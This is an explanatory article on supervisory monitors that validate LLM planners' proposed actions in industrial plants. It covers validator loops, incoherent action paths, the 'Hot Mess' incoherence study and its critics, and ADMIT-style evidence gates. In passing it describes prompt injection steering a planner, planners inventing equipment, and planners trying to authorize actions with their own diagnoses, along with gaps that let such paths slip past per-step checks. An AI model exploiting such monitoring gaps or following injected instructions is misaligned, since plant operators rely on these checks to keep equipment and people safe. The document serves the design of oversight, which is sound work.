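# Supervisory monitors that detect and block incoherent action paths from AI planners in industrial systems

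## Where the monitor sits between the AI planner and the plant

A supervisory monitor is a layer of software between an AI planner and the controllers of an industrial plant. The planner, often a large language model (LLM), proposes actions such as setting a new temperature target, starting a spare pump or moving valves in a given sequence. The monitor examines each proposal and either passes it on or refuses it. A sequence of proposals, together with the planner's stated reasons for them, is called an action path. An action path is incoherent when its steps contradict each other, the stated reasons, the known state of the plant or the planner's recent proposals. Each step of an incoherent path can look ordinary on its own, so a monitor usually runs several checks, each for a different kind of problem.

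In a small hypothetical plant, a mixing tank has an inlet valve, a drain valve and a heater. The heater may run only when the liquid is above a minimum level, because a heating element burns out in air. An LLM planner controls the tank and submits one plan a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift. Each plan contains one or more actions, and if the monitor rejects any of them, it returns the whole plan to the planner. A plan that empties the tank and then turns on the heater, with no refill in between, is incoherent, although both actions are routine.

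### The layers, from the valves up

The bottom layer consists of sensors and actuators. On the tank, these are a level gauge, a thermometer, the two valves and the heater. Above them is the basic control system, whose controllers hold temperatures, levels, speeds and positions at target values called setpoints. Each controller repeatedly compares a measurement with its setpoint and moves an actuator to reduce the difference. It does this even when the setpoint is a bad one.

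*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes every layer of a simulated chemical plant. A reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, a distillation column separates the liquid, and eight controllers update once a minute. Twenty-two alarms warn the operators when a measurement crosses a threshold, but they don't change the process themselves, so someone has to act on them.

An interlock is a fixed rule that prevents or forces an action under a stated condition, such as "no heating below the minimum level". Some interlocks run in the ordinary control equipment, but those that guard against serious accidents belong in a safety instrumented system, which is separate, certified equipment. HSE's *Functional safety*, guidance from the British safety regulator, describes such a system as sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition, plus final elements such as valves that bring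 about a safe state. The OperAItor plant has eleven simulated interlocks. One of them cuts the reactor heating and starts emergency cooling at 348 K, which is above the highest temperature setpoint an operator or planner can choose, 340 K. Six of the eleven also stop the whole plant. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that a setpoint inside the permitted range does not guarantee that the plant will stay within safe limits while moving to it.

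Human operators work above all this. They read alarms, procedures and trends, work out the likely cause of a disturbance, and try to bring the plant to a safe state before an interlock stops it. They also handle the faults that nobody anticipated at design time. A planner takes over some of that work, so it belongs at the operators' level and uses commands that an operator could give.

Vyas and Mercangöz write the resulting order of authority as three steps:

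$$u^{\text{sup}} = \mathcal{A}_{\text{sup}}(u^{\text{BPCS}}, a), \qquad u^{\text{SIS}} = \mathcal{A}_{\text{SIS}}(u^{\text{sup}}, q), \qquad u^{\text{act}} = \mathcal{F}(u^{\text{SIS}}, f)$$

Here $u^{\text{BPCS}}$ is the basic control system's command, for example to the heater, and $a$ is the planner's action. The rule $\mathcal{A}_{\text{sup}}$ combines the two into $u^{\text{sup}}$. The variable $q$ records which interlocks are currently in force, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{SIS}}$ overwrites the command wherever one of them applies, which gives $u^{\text{SIS}}$. Equipment faults $f$ change the command as described by $\mathcal{F}$, and $u^{\text{act}}$ is what the process receives.

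Each step can overrule the one before it. If the planner commands more heat when the tank level is low, the interlock holds the heater off. But if the heater's relay has stuck closed, the heater stays on despite the interlock. The monitor acts before all three steps, determining whether $a$ enters the first equation.

### What planners do, and how far plants let them act

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes planners that help a plant recover from faults. Sometimes the planner has to change the route. In one example, three batch tanks normally empty through a main pump, and when that pump fails the planner has to send the liquid through a bypass pump. In other cases it has to change setpoints. If deposits foul a reactor's cooling, the cooling valve gradually opens all the way. Demanding more cooling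 would then achieve nothing, but lowering the inflow would help. Most real plants need both kinds of change, first a new route or operating mode and then new setpoints. In OperAItor, the planner may also change the production rate and start standby pumps.

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier projects that used LLMs to adjust thermostats and fans in buildings, coordinate and schedule work on a production line, and weigh economic against environmental goals for a gas–oil separation plant. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Stuttgart, Xia (2026) used LLM agents to turn a user's task into an executable production process. Xia's prototypes still needed human intervention in safety-critical conditions, and the two recovery frameworks from Vyas's group have so far run on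 simulated plants.

Operating companies have been more cautious. The furthest-reaching public case seems to be Borouge's petrochemical complex at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, where Borouge completed a proof of concept for "AI-powered autonomous operations" with the automation company Honeywell after trials in 2025, according to the January release *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026). In June Honeywell (2026) introduced the platform, Experion Cognition, which makes both recommendations and "automated decisions", and planned to sell it from the third quarter. Honeywell claims that in several pilots the platform's predictions came an average of five to ten minutes before alarm incidents. All of this is a vendor's account of its own product, and Honeywell does not report in its announcement how many decisions took effect without an operator, how many were blocked, or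 whether an LLM makes them.

In other systems, a person reviews the AI's output before it affects the plant. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, runs AI process models at its sites in Marl and Antwerp, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. The models, which are fast stand-ins for a process simulation rather than LLM planners, suggest operating conditions within seconds, and operators review the suggestions before adjusting anything. In one distillation process, daily steam consumption averaged 6% lower after operators got a dashboard based on the models. Automatic transfer of the results to the control system is still in development.

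In late 2026, vendors announced agents that move towards greater autonomy but do not quite reach it. Chemical Processing reported in October that Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise plan agents that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions", with plant personnel in control of critical decisions. *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026), published in Processing Magazine, describes new agents that carry out tasks in process-simulation and refinery-planning software, which is well removed from direct control of plant equipment. TechTarget says industrial agents are currently used more for coordination than for control, which fits these cases.

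CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, also advises caution in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which it wrote with eight other national bodies. The document uses the standard hierarchy of plant levels, from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. LLMs typically work at levels 4 and 5, and predictive machine learning works below them. A planner that changes setpoints acts lower, at level 2 or 3, where LLMs are still unusual. CISA advises plants to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, and adds that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

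### The proposal loop

The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues reduces the exchange between planner and monitor to three formulas. It begins with a prompt, the text that the planner receives:

$$p_t = \Phi(x_t, f_t, c_t, h_t), \qquad c_t = R(\mathcal{K}, x_t, f_t)$$

The subscript $t$ marks the moment of decision. The plant's state at that moment is $x_t$ (level, temperature and valve positions for the tank), and $f_t$ is whatever the fault-detection software has found. $\mathcal{K}$ is a knowledge graph, a database of this plant's equipment, connections, limits and procedures. $R$ retrieves the parts of it relevant to the current state and fault, and $c_t$ is the result. Feedback from earlier refusals is in $h_t$, which is empty on the first attempt. $\Phi$ assembles all of this into the prompt $p_t$.

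The planner then answers:

$$\hat{a}_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p_t)$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the LLM with trained parameters $\theta$. Given the prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer (the dot stands for "any answer"), and the sign $\sim$ means that the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different actions. The answer drawn is the candidate action $\hat{a}_t$, with a hat because it is only a proposal. It must come from $\mathcal{A}$, the set of supervisory actions open to the planner. The planner must write its proposal in a fixed structure, such as "heater, setpoint, 60 °C", so that software can parse it without interpreting free text.

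The third formula is the monitor's:

$$z_t = V(x_t, \hat{a}_t, \mathcal{K}, \mathcal{M})$$

$V$ is the monitor, which the tutorial calls the validator, and $z_t$ is its verdict. $\mathcal{M}$ is a model of how the plant responds. It can be a set of fixed rules for which state follows which, or a digital twin. A digital twin is a simulation that runs in step with the plant, and the monitor can use it to try an action first. The action goes ahead only if $z_t = \text{accept}$.

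Suppose the batch in the tank is cold and the level has fallen below the heating minimum. The planner proposes to turn on the heater. The monitor finds the minimum in $\mathcal{K}$, compares it with the level in $x_t$ and rejects the proposal. The software adds the reason to $h_t$ and includes it in a new prompt, and the planner then proposes to open the inlet valve first. Vyas and colleagues argue that the planner reaches an acceptable proposal much faster if the refusal names the limit, the size of the breach and the actuator. This seems right, but their tutorial contains no performance figures to support it. If the planner produces no acceptable proposal within a fixed number of attempts, or within a time window in *From Detection to Action*, the loop ends and control passes to an engineered fallback, which is a response designed in advance.

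Read literally, the third formula gives $V$ the plant's state and the candidate action, but not the planner's reasons or its earlier proposals. A planner that opened the inlet valve one minute, closed it the next and opened it again could pass every time, provided each action was admissible in the state where it was proposed. To detect incoherent action paths, a monitor also needs the history of proposals. The planner and monitor also share a weakness because both draw on $\mathcal{K}$. If someone has entered the wrong minimum level in the knowledge graph, the planner will propose heating too early and the monitor will allow it. The tutorial's readiness check therefore includes human review of the interlocks and mappings in the graph.

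### Why the planner only proposes, and why the safety system stays

LLMs can invent component names, propose actions the plant cannot perform and ignore actuator limits. Vyas and colleagues consider them unsuitable for direct control for these reasons, and their first safety principle is that the LLM "never holds execution authority". Because an LLM's answer is a random draw, as in the second formula, a hundred good answers to a prompt do not guarantee that the next will be good. The planner is also exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in the plant text it reads and may be able to steer its proposals. If the planner could also execute those proposals, the attacker would have access to the controllers.

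A monitor that catches dangerous proposals does not justify spending less on the safety instrumented system, because the monitor checks only the planner's proposals and many hazards arise without one. For example, if a pump fails while the planner is idle, the monitor has no proposal to block.

The monitor may also depend on the same sensors as the basic control system. One of the faults in OperAItor makes the reactor's pressure reading 1.2 bar too low. The controller, which normally holds 3.0 bar, would then raise the true pressure towards 4.2 bar, and a monitor that relied on the same reading would detect nothing wrong. The first pressure interlock would still act, at 4.0 bar, because the simulated interlocks use the true pressure in the model. This assumption is generous, since the separate sensors of a real safety system can also fail.

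The safety system can't do the monitor's job either. It acts only after the plant has crossed a limit, often by stopping production. Many bad actions would never trip it. For example, the wrong liquid in the mixing tank can ruin a batch at a safe temperature. The monitor is useful partly because it helps keep a planner from creating extra demands, which are occasions when a protective layer has to act.

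### Two ways for the monitor to be wrong

The monitor has two possible verdicts, and the action is either sound or unsound, so there are four outcomes.

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound action** (heat a full tank) | Correct acceptance: the batch warms up | **False block** (false positive): the batch waits for no good reason |
| **Unsound action** (heat an empty tank) | **Missed action** (false negative): only the layers below can still prevent damage | Correct refusal: the reason goes back to the planner |

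The false-block rate is the share of sound actions that the monitor blocks, and the missed-action rate is the share of unsound actions that it allows. A monitor that blocks everything has a missed-action rate of zero, but it is useless and may do harm. Vyas and Mercangöz note that overly strict conditions can exclude a beneficial intervention. For example, when a pump has failed and the level is falling, wrongly blocking the standby pump may lead to a plant stop.

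Measuring the rates of false blocks and missed unsound actions requires a standard of soundness other than the monitor's own verdict. In a simulator, researchers can carry out a blocked action anyway and see what happens. They can't do this in a live plant, so false blocks there are hard to count. Unsound actions that the monitor misses may later lead to a spoiled batch or a trip, but by then other events have usually occurred that make the cause harder to trace.

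The chance that a refused plan is unsound also depends on how often the planner errs. CISA asks plant owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives. In the tank example, suppose that 10 of the 480 plans in a shift are unsound, and that the monitor catches all ten but also refuses 2% of the 470 sound ones. It would then wrongly block about nine plans, so nearly half of its refusals would be mistakes.

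## What makes an action path incoherent, and how often planners produce one

The tank example assumed ten unsound plans per shift. To measure the rate instead, someone would have to define an incoherent path precisely and count such paths in a real planner's output. At least five kinds can occur on the mixing tank, and the monitor needs different information to detect each one. Defining them is manageable, but counting them is harder, and nobody seems to have published a count for an industrial plant. The best-known research on incoherence in AI systems measures something different.

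### Five kinds of incoherence

Two steps conflict when each defeats the other, as when a plan to raise a tank's level opens the inlet and the drain together. To detect the conflict, the monitor needs the whole plan, including the timing of the steps. It also needs the plan's purpose, because operators deliberately open both valves to flush a tank, and a simple rule against that combination would block every flush.

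A step has an unmet precondition when something that must be true before it starts is false, as when the planner heats an empty tank. The monitor needs a list of preconditions for each action and the state of the plant at the moment the step would begin, which is often not the current state. Suppose the tank is full and the plan is "drain, then heat". The level is fine now but will be too low by the second step. If the tank is empty and the plan is "fill, then heat", the level is too low now but will be fine by then. A monitor that compares every step with the current gauge reading gets both plans wrong: it misses the unsound one and blocks the sound one. It has to carry the state forward instead:

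$$x_k = \mathcal{M}(x_{k-1}, a_k)$$

Here $x_0$ is the current state, $a_k$ is step $k$, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the plant model from the proposal loop. The preconditions of $a_k$ must hold in $x_{k-1}$, the state produced by the earlier steps.

A step can also contradict the planner's stated reason for it. For example, the planner writes that the batch is too hot and then raises the heater's setpoint from 60 °C to 70 °C. To detect this, the monitor needs a table showing whether each action raises or lowers each measurement, and it needs the reason in a form it can compare with the action, such as a field that reads "intended effect: temperature down". If the reason is free text, another language model has to interpret it, which adds a source of mistakes. Agreement between reason and action is only weak evidence that the action is sound, because an LLM can write a matching reason for a bad action.

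The fourth kind is a reversal without new evidence, as with the inlet valve that the planner opens, closes and opens again in successive minutes. To detect one, the monitor needs the history of proposals, the measurements at the time of each proposal, and a threshold for what counts as new evidence. If the level gauge shows 41%, 41% and 42% over those minutes and normally fluctuates by a percentage point, the change to 42% doesn't count. A refusal does count, since the planner is supposed to change its proposal after one. The check can also block a planner from correcting its own earlier mistake, because the correction reverses a decision without any new measurement.

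Finally, a plan can rely on a physically impossible effect. Say the tank holds 1,000 litres of water at 20 °C, the heater delivers 50 kW, and the plan is to heat the batch to 60 °C in five minutes and then drain it to the next vessel. Heating a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.18 kJ, so the batch needs

$$1{,}000 \times 4.18 \times 40 \approx 167{,}000 \text{ kJ},$$

which takes a 50 kW heater about 56 minutes. The heating step is harmless, but the drain would open on a batch that is still nearly cold. The monitor needs at least a rough energy or mass balance for this check, and the planner must state what effect it expects and when. If the planner submits only "heater, setpoint, 60 °C", there is no expectation to test.

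### The Hot Mess experiments

The research that comes closest to measuring how often AI systems behave incoherently is from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. They asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. To find out, they gave the same model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

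$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the spread of its answers around their own average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions $q_i$:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}$$

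It runs from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes are pure scatter.

For a small example, suppose the right heater setpoint is 60 °C, and two planners each answer the same prompt four times.

| | Proposals (°C) | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 64, 66, 64, 66 | 65 | 25 | 1 | 26 | 4% |
| Planner B | 56, 66, 56, 66 | 61 | 1 | 25 | 26 | 96% |

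Both planners miss by four degrees half the time and by six degrees the other half, so their errors are equal in size. Planner A always runs hot, so an engineer could fix most of its error by subtracting five degrees, but Planner B has no such simple correction.

Hägele and colleagues adapted the formula to each task. On multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge, they compared probabilities instead of temperatures. On programming tasks from SWE-bench, where a model repairs faults in real software over many steps, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed and measured the squared distance from a perfect score. They also used questions about AI safety, and trained small models of their own to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the minimum of a mathematical function. They tested the commercial models Claude Sonnet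 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. All of these models are now more than a year old.

The clearest result is that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer. Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so this could just show that hard questions produce scattered mistakes. To check, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length for GPQA and at the median number of actions for SWE-bench. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although their accuracy was about the same. This rules out difficulty as the whole explanation, but it doesn't prove that length causes the incoherence, because a model that has already gone wrong may take longer to finish.

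By contrast, raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So the length result isn't a reason to cut a planner's thinking time. A more sensible precaution is to be more suspicious of a plan that took unusually long to produce or has unusually many steps.

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose. Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. In the experiment where models imitated an algorithm, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

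The paper forecasts from these results that AIs will "sometimes cause industrial accidents (due to unpredictable misbehavior)" but will less often pursue a wrong goal consistently. In a summary, the same team imagines an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. None of the experiments involved an industrial plant, real or simulated. The closest was SWE-bench, where a bad action breaks a software test and damages no equipment. The forecast extrapolates from exam questions and code, and the summary calls the results only "a piece of evidence" for it.

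Error-incoherence also doesn't measure how often a planner goes wrong. It can be 100% for a planner that errs once a year, and it is zero for one that makes the same mistake every minute. A plant would have to count unsound plans in its own simulator or logs to find how often they occur.

### What the critics dispute

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects mainly to the word "incoherence". The word ordinarily suggests muddled behaviour, but the paper uses it for the share of a model's error that comes from variance. The critique gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance, even though it's almost always right. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. The critique also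 argues that the findings on model size are mixed at best, and that the paper draws conclusions about far more capable systems that results of this kind could not support. It says the paper could still fairly have reported the finding on task length.

Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*, conceded that parts of the team's blog post were "sloppy" and said they had revised it. The post now specifies that the measure concerns the make-up of errors, not how many errors a model makes or how self-consistent its successful attempts are. The latest version of the paper likewise uses "error-incoherence", where the abstract on the ICLR conference's website has "incoherence".

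He defended the findings themselves, writing that the link between task length and error-incoherence is "extremely robust" and that in two of three settings, more intelligent systems make less consistent errors. The second defence is weak because one of those two settings is the imitated algorithm and the other is a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by their impressions of intelligence and coherence. In the third setting, which used actual LLMs, the relationship was mixed.

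A more important criticism for the design of a monitor is that the measure merges failures with different causes. Suppose a planner turns on the tank's heater while a technician is working on it. The maintenance notice may have been at the start of a long prompt, and the planner may have stopped using it by the twelfth step. The notice may instead have been in a database that the planner could have searched but didn't, or the planner may have considered the notice but given production priority. If the mistake occurs on only some runs, the measure counts it as variance in all three cases.

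The remedies differ, though. Repeating the notice just before the decision would help with the first failure, and requiring a search would help with the second, but the third requires changing the planner's priorities or training. An engineer can also diagnose a failure by trying these remedies. If the planner behaves correctly once the notice is repeated, it had probably lost track of the notice.

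Hägele and colleagues have accepted part of this. A reply from their side, beneath *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure. It also lists notions of coherence that the team did not study, including whether the errors within a single transcript are related. The team's summary adds that describing complex incoherent behaviour in more natural settings "remains an important problem", but neither the reply nor the summary separates the causes.

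### Scatter across runs and contradiction within one path

The five kinds of incoherence on the tank are faults within a single path. Error-incoherence compares many runs of the same task. Either can occur without the other, as the tank shows when the planner is supposed to fill it and heat the batch to 60 °C:

| | Same plan on every run | Different plans on different runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Steps fit together** | Fill, then heat to 66 °C | Fill, then heat to 56 °C on some runs and 66 °C on others |
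| **Steps contradict each other** | Drain, then heat | Drain, then heat on some runs; fill with the drain open on others |

Error-incoherence depends on how a planner's output varies between runs, not on whether each plan is coherent. A planner that drains the tank and then heats it on every run has an error-incoherence of zero, even though all of its paths are incoherent. One that fills the tank and heats it to either 56 °C or 66 °C scores high, although no single plan contradicts itself. A monitor that receives one of those plans cannot detect the variation unless it resamples the planner by sending the same prompt again before anything moves. Differences between the resampled plans are not always errors, since a planner may reasonably pick at random between two equally good standby pumps.

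Scatter across runs does become visible in one ordinary situation. When the plant is steady, the planner receives nearly the same prompt every minute, so its successive proposals amount to repeated runs. Suppose it proposes 60 °C with probability $p = 0.9$ and 62 °C otherwise, and each draw is independent of the last. The chance that two successive proposals differ is

$$2p(1-p) = 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18.$$

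Over the 479 transitions in a shift of 480 plans, that comes to about 86 setpoint changes made without new evidence. A monitor that records proposals would detect the pattern. Including the planner's recent decisions in its prompt would probably reduce the number of these changes, because the draws would no longer be independent. However, the feedback $h_t$ in the proposal loop described earlier contains only refusals.

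### Consistent and still wrong: the kiln trial at RISE

A planner can also produce a coherent action path that ruins the product. The Swedish research institute RISE tested AI agents on a simulated sawmill, according to the electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen. The agents monitored a kiln that dries timber, diagnosed faults and requested actions within set limits. When a humidity sensor's readings gradually became wrong, none of the AI models identified the fault. No alarm went off, and the simulated timber was damaged.

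Suppose the drifting sensor showed the air as more humid than it was. (Elektroniktidningen doesn't report the direction.) A planner would then propose more ventilation to dry the air, with high humidity as the reason. The steps would fit together, the preconditions would hold according to the instruments, and the action would match the reason. Because the drift was gradual, it wouldn't cause the planner to reverse itself, and more ventilation can physically produce drier air. The path would pass all five checks, but the timber would dry too fast and crack.

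This is bias as *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the term, because every model that relies on the sensor errs in the same direction. Resampling the planner or switching to a different model that receives the same reading would produce the same mistake.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, makes a related criticism of the paper, that its measure tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are consistent with reality. She worries about models whose answers stay orderly while gradually losing touch with the facts, and she has a commercial interest as the founder of a venture that offers a method for detecting such drift. The criticism goes too far as a description of the experiments, because the bias term does measure the distance from the right answer. But this is possible only where somebody knows the right answer, as with exam questions and unit tests.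 A plant with one humidity sensor has no known right answer to compare against, so Kinne's criticism applies there. At RISE the drift was in the sensor rather than in the model, but a monitor that relies on the same sensor could not tell the two apart.

The trial is a warning, but it doesn't establish how often planners produce incoherent paths. Elektroniktidningen doesn't name the models or report how many runs there were, how far the sensor drifted or whether a human operator would have noticed. The trial is part of OTTO, a project funded by the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova. RISE coordinates the project, which runs until April 2029, according to Vinnova's page *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*, so more detailed results may follow.

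Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told Elektroniktidningen that an agent is "exactly as good as its tools let it see". RISE is now working on ways to add context to industrial data, such as what each sensor measures, its location, its unit and the plausible values for that process. A reading of 50 °C is normal in a timber kiln but may indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. Such context should help planners and monitors interpret correct readings. It would help less with slow drift, because a sensor can be off by several points and still show a plausible value. To catch drift, the monitor needs an independent source, such as a second humidity sensor or the weight of a sample board, which shows how much water the timber has lost.

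## Checking one action against limits, permissions and evidence

A monitor can catch many bad proposals by testing each action by itself against limits, permissions and measurements, without simulating the plant or looking for contradictions between steps. These checks are lookups and comparisons that take almost no computation, so they run first, and a proposal that fails one never reaches the slower checks. They are also deterministic, so the same proposal in the same plant state always gets the same result.

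### Form, equipment, range and rate

The monitor must first be able to read the command. In OperAItor, the simulated acetone plant described earlier, the planner can change a setpoint or the production rate, start a standby pump, operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, acknowledge alarms, request interlock resets, or do nothing. It has no command for changing a trip threshold or retuning a controller, so any attempt to do either fails at this point.

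The monitor then looks up the equipment, which catches invented names such as "heater 3" on a tank with one heater, and compares the value with the permitted range. If the mixing tank's heater accepts setpoints from 20 to 80 °C, a proposal of 600 °C fails. Vyas and Mercangöz group these tests into an executability check, which every proposal must pass before any other validation. The plant can carry out a command that passes this check, but the command may not help.

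A rate limit restricts how quickly a value may change. Suppose the heater's setpoint may move by at most 5 °C in any ten minutes, because faster heating scorches the liquid around the element. A monitor that compares each proposal only with the current setpoint can't enforce this. A planner that submits one plan a minute could raise the setpoint by 5 °C ten times, a total of 50 °C, without ever failing the check. The monitor has to compare the new setpoint $s_{\text{new}}$ with every setpoint in force during the previous ten minutes:

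$$\max_{0 \le \tau \le 10} \left| s_{\text{new}} - s(t-\tau) \right| \le 5\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

Here $s(t-\tau)$ is the setpoint $\tau$ minutes ago. So even this simple check needs some history.

### Authority and operating mode

A command can be well formed and within range, yet outside the planner's authority. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company Refiant and Imperial College London, defines three levels of authority. At level A0, the planner may explain, recommend checks and suggest that someone else take over, but it may not issue instructions to the plant. At A1, it may propose limited corrections for a person to approve. At A2, it may propose actions within a fixed set of commands and operating limits without a person's approval.

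The planner's authority can shrink during a disturbance, for example when the evidence becomes unreliable, but the planner can't gain authority by claiming to need it. This rule is sensible because the planner writes persuasively and may be following an injected instruction.

Permissions also depend on the operating mode. OperAItor has three modes: normal, upset (after a confirmed fault, or while an interlock still needs a reset) and emergency (after a plant trip). In emergency mode, the planner may not change setpoints. Modes would also solve the problem with the mixing tank, where a rule against opening the inlet and drain together blocked every flush. The plant could enforce the rule in production mode and drop it in cleaning mode, provided someone other than the planner sets the mode.

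### The ADMIT gates

ADMIT (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions) adds checks on the planner's reasons. Misra and colleagues designed their version to grade an LLM's advice offline, and they warn in their white paper that a passing verdict is not permission to act on a real plant. Vyas and Mercangöz then built the same checks into OperAItor as a monitor that blocks proposals before they take effect.

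The planner must submit a record with each command that cites its evidence, lists the checks it performed, names the hazard and explains the action. The monitor compares the record with the requirements for that kind of command. An ordinary setpoint change requires relevant process evidence, and the procedure also requires the control loop to be in automatic operation and its measurement to be verified. Opening the reactor's blowdown valve, which releases gas, requires pressure-related evidence and a recovery plan.

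The record then goes through four gates:

- **T0, record integrity:** the record is complete and its references are valid.
- **T1, evidence:** the cited evidence is in a trusted record of plant data, called the ledger, and is of the kind that the command requires.
- **T2, hazard:** the planner has identified the relevant hazard and supplied the required information about it.
- **T3, operational admissibility:** the planner has the authority for this command in this mode, and the record meets the requirements on procedure, confidence, reversibility and recovery.

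An optional gate, T4, simulates the consequences.

A strong result at one gate cannot make up for a failure at another. Misra and colleagues calculate an overall score $A$ only for records that pass every gate from T0 to T4:

$$A = \begin{cases} \text{no score} & \text{if any gate fails} \\ 0.15s_1 + 0.15s_2 + 0.20s_3 + 0.30s_4 + 0.20s_5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The terms $s_1$ to $s_4$ grade, from 0 to 1, how well the record meets gates T1 to T4, and $s_5$ grades the action's usefulness. If the monitor used only the weighted sum, an action the planner had no authority to take ($s_3 = 0$) could still score 0.80 and outrank a permitted one. A monitor that only accepts or refuses actions needs just the first line.

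### One tank command, accepted and refused

Suppose the planner wants to raise the heater's setpoint from 55 to 60 °C, and the setpoint has not changed for an hour. The heating procedure requires the tank to be at least 30% full. On Monday the level gauge shows 80%. On Tuesday it shows 22%, but the planner has concluded that the gauge is faulty and the tank is full. The command passes the form, equipment, range and rate checks on both days.

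| Gate | Monday, gauge at 80% | Tuesday, gauge at 22% |
|---|---|---|
| T0, record integrity | Pass: the record is complete | Pass: the record is complete |
| T1, evidence | Pass: the planner cites the level and temperature readings, and both are in the ledger | **Fail:** the planner cites its own diagnosis that the tank is full |
| T2, hazard | Pass: the planner names heating without enough liquid | Pass: the planner names the same hazard |
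| T3, operational admissibility | Pass: the planner has authority, the mode is normal and the level is above 30% | **Fail:** the level in the ledger is below 30% |
| Verdict | Accepted | Refused |

If the monitor reported only the first failure on Tuesday, the planner might resubmit the same command, citing the gauge reading instead. The command would then pass the evidence check, but T3 would block it because of the low level. Misra and colleagues recommend reporting the first failure along with the complete list of failures, which would prevent the wasted attempt.

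The planner may be right about the gauge, but it should still ask someone to check it before heating anything. ADMIT treats "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions, so a planner with a justified suspicion can propose one of these.

### Why the planner's diagnosis is not evidence

If the monitor accepted the planner's own diagnosis as evidence, the planner could authorize its own actions. For example, if it wrongly diagnosed a tank as full, that diagnosis would be enough to pass the evidence check. The more confident the wrong diagnosis, the stronger the recorded evidence would appear.

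OperAItor's software therefore builds the ledger without the planner. It collects measurements, trends, alarms, interlock and pump states, and statistics that show how far the plant has departed from normal operation. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so later tampering is detectable. Facts from the plant's knowledge graph also count as trusted context. The LLM's diagnosis is available as a hypothesis, but the planner cannot use it to satisfy an evidence requirement. Misra and colleagues give the general rule that a statement deserves trust because of where it came from, not because a model describes it as trustworthy.

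Vyas and Mercangöz also measured how often the diagnoses were right. In each of 20 fault scenarios, they checked the ranking of suspected faults when the monitoring software first confirmed a problem. A fixed set of rules ranked a true fault first in 14 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15 and GPT-5 mini in 18. All three ranked a true fault in the top three every time. These rankings are good enough for deciding where to look, but a monitor that treated the top-ranked fault as established would have relied on a false cause in two to six scenarios, depending on the method.

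In some of the errors, the models confused a restricted gas vent with a faulty pressure sensor. This is a bad mistake because the pressure reading is correct when the vent is restricted but misleading when the sensor is faulty. Newer models would probably do better than these two from 2025, but the objection to circular evidence would remain however accurate the model became.

### Checking proposals against the plant's drawings

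A monitor's rules can also come from the plant's piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show every vessel, valve, pump and instrument and how they connect. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) uses these diagrams in a four-layer framework called Autonomous Action Execution. The LLM works only in an observation layer, where it receives plant states, measurements, diagrams and procedures as text and makes proposals. Schall calls this the Monitor layer, although the LLM in it does the planner's job. Deterministic verification and execution agents make the safety-critical decisions.

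The verification software treats the diagram as a graph, with equipment as points and pipes as links, and runs four checks. On the mixing tank, they might work like this:

- **Tag existence.** Every item on a diagram has a label, called a tag. A command to valve V-7 fails if the diagram contains no V-7.
- **Actuatability.** The level gauge has a tag, but a command to open it fails because a gauge can't open.
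- **Fail-state consistency.** Many valves move to a fixed position when they lose power or air. A proposal that relies on the drain staying open after a power failure is wrong if that valve fails closed.
- **Downstream impact.** The software follows the pipes from the drain to find which equipment would receive the liquid.

The monitor also has a list of forbidden actions for each scenario.

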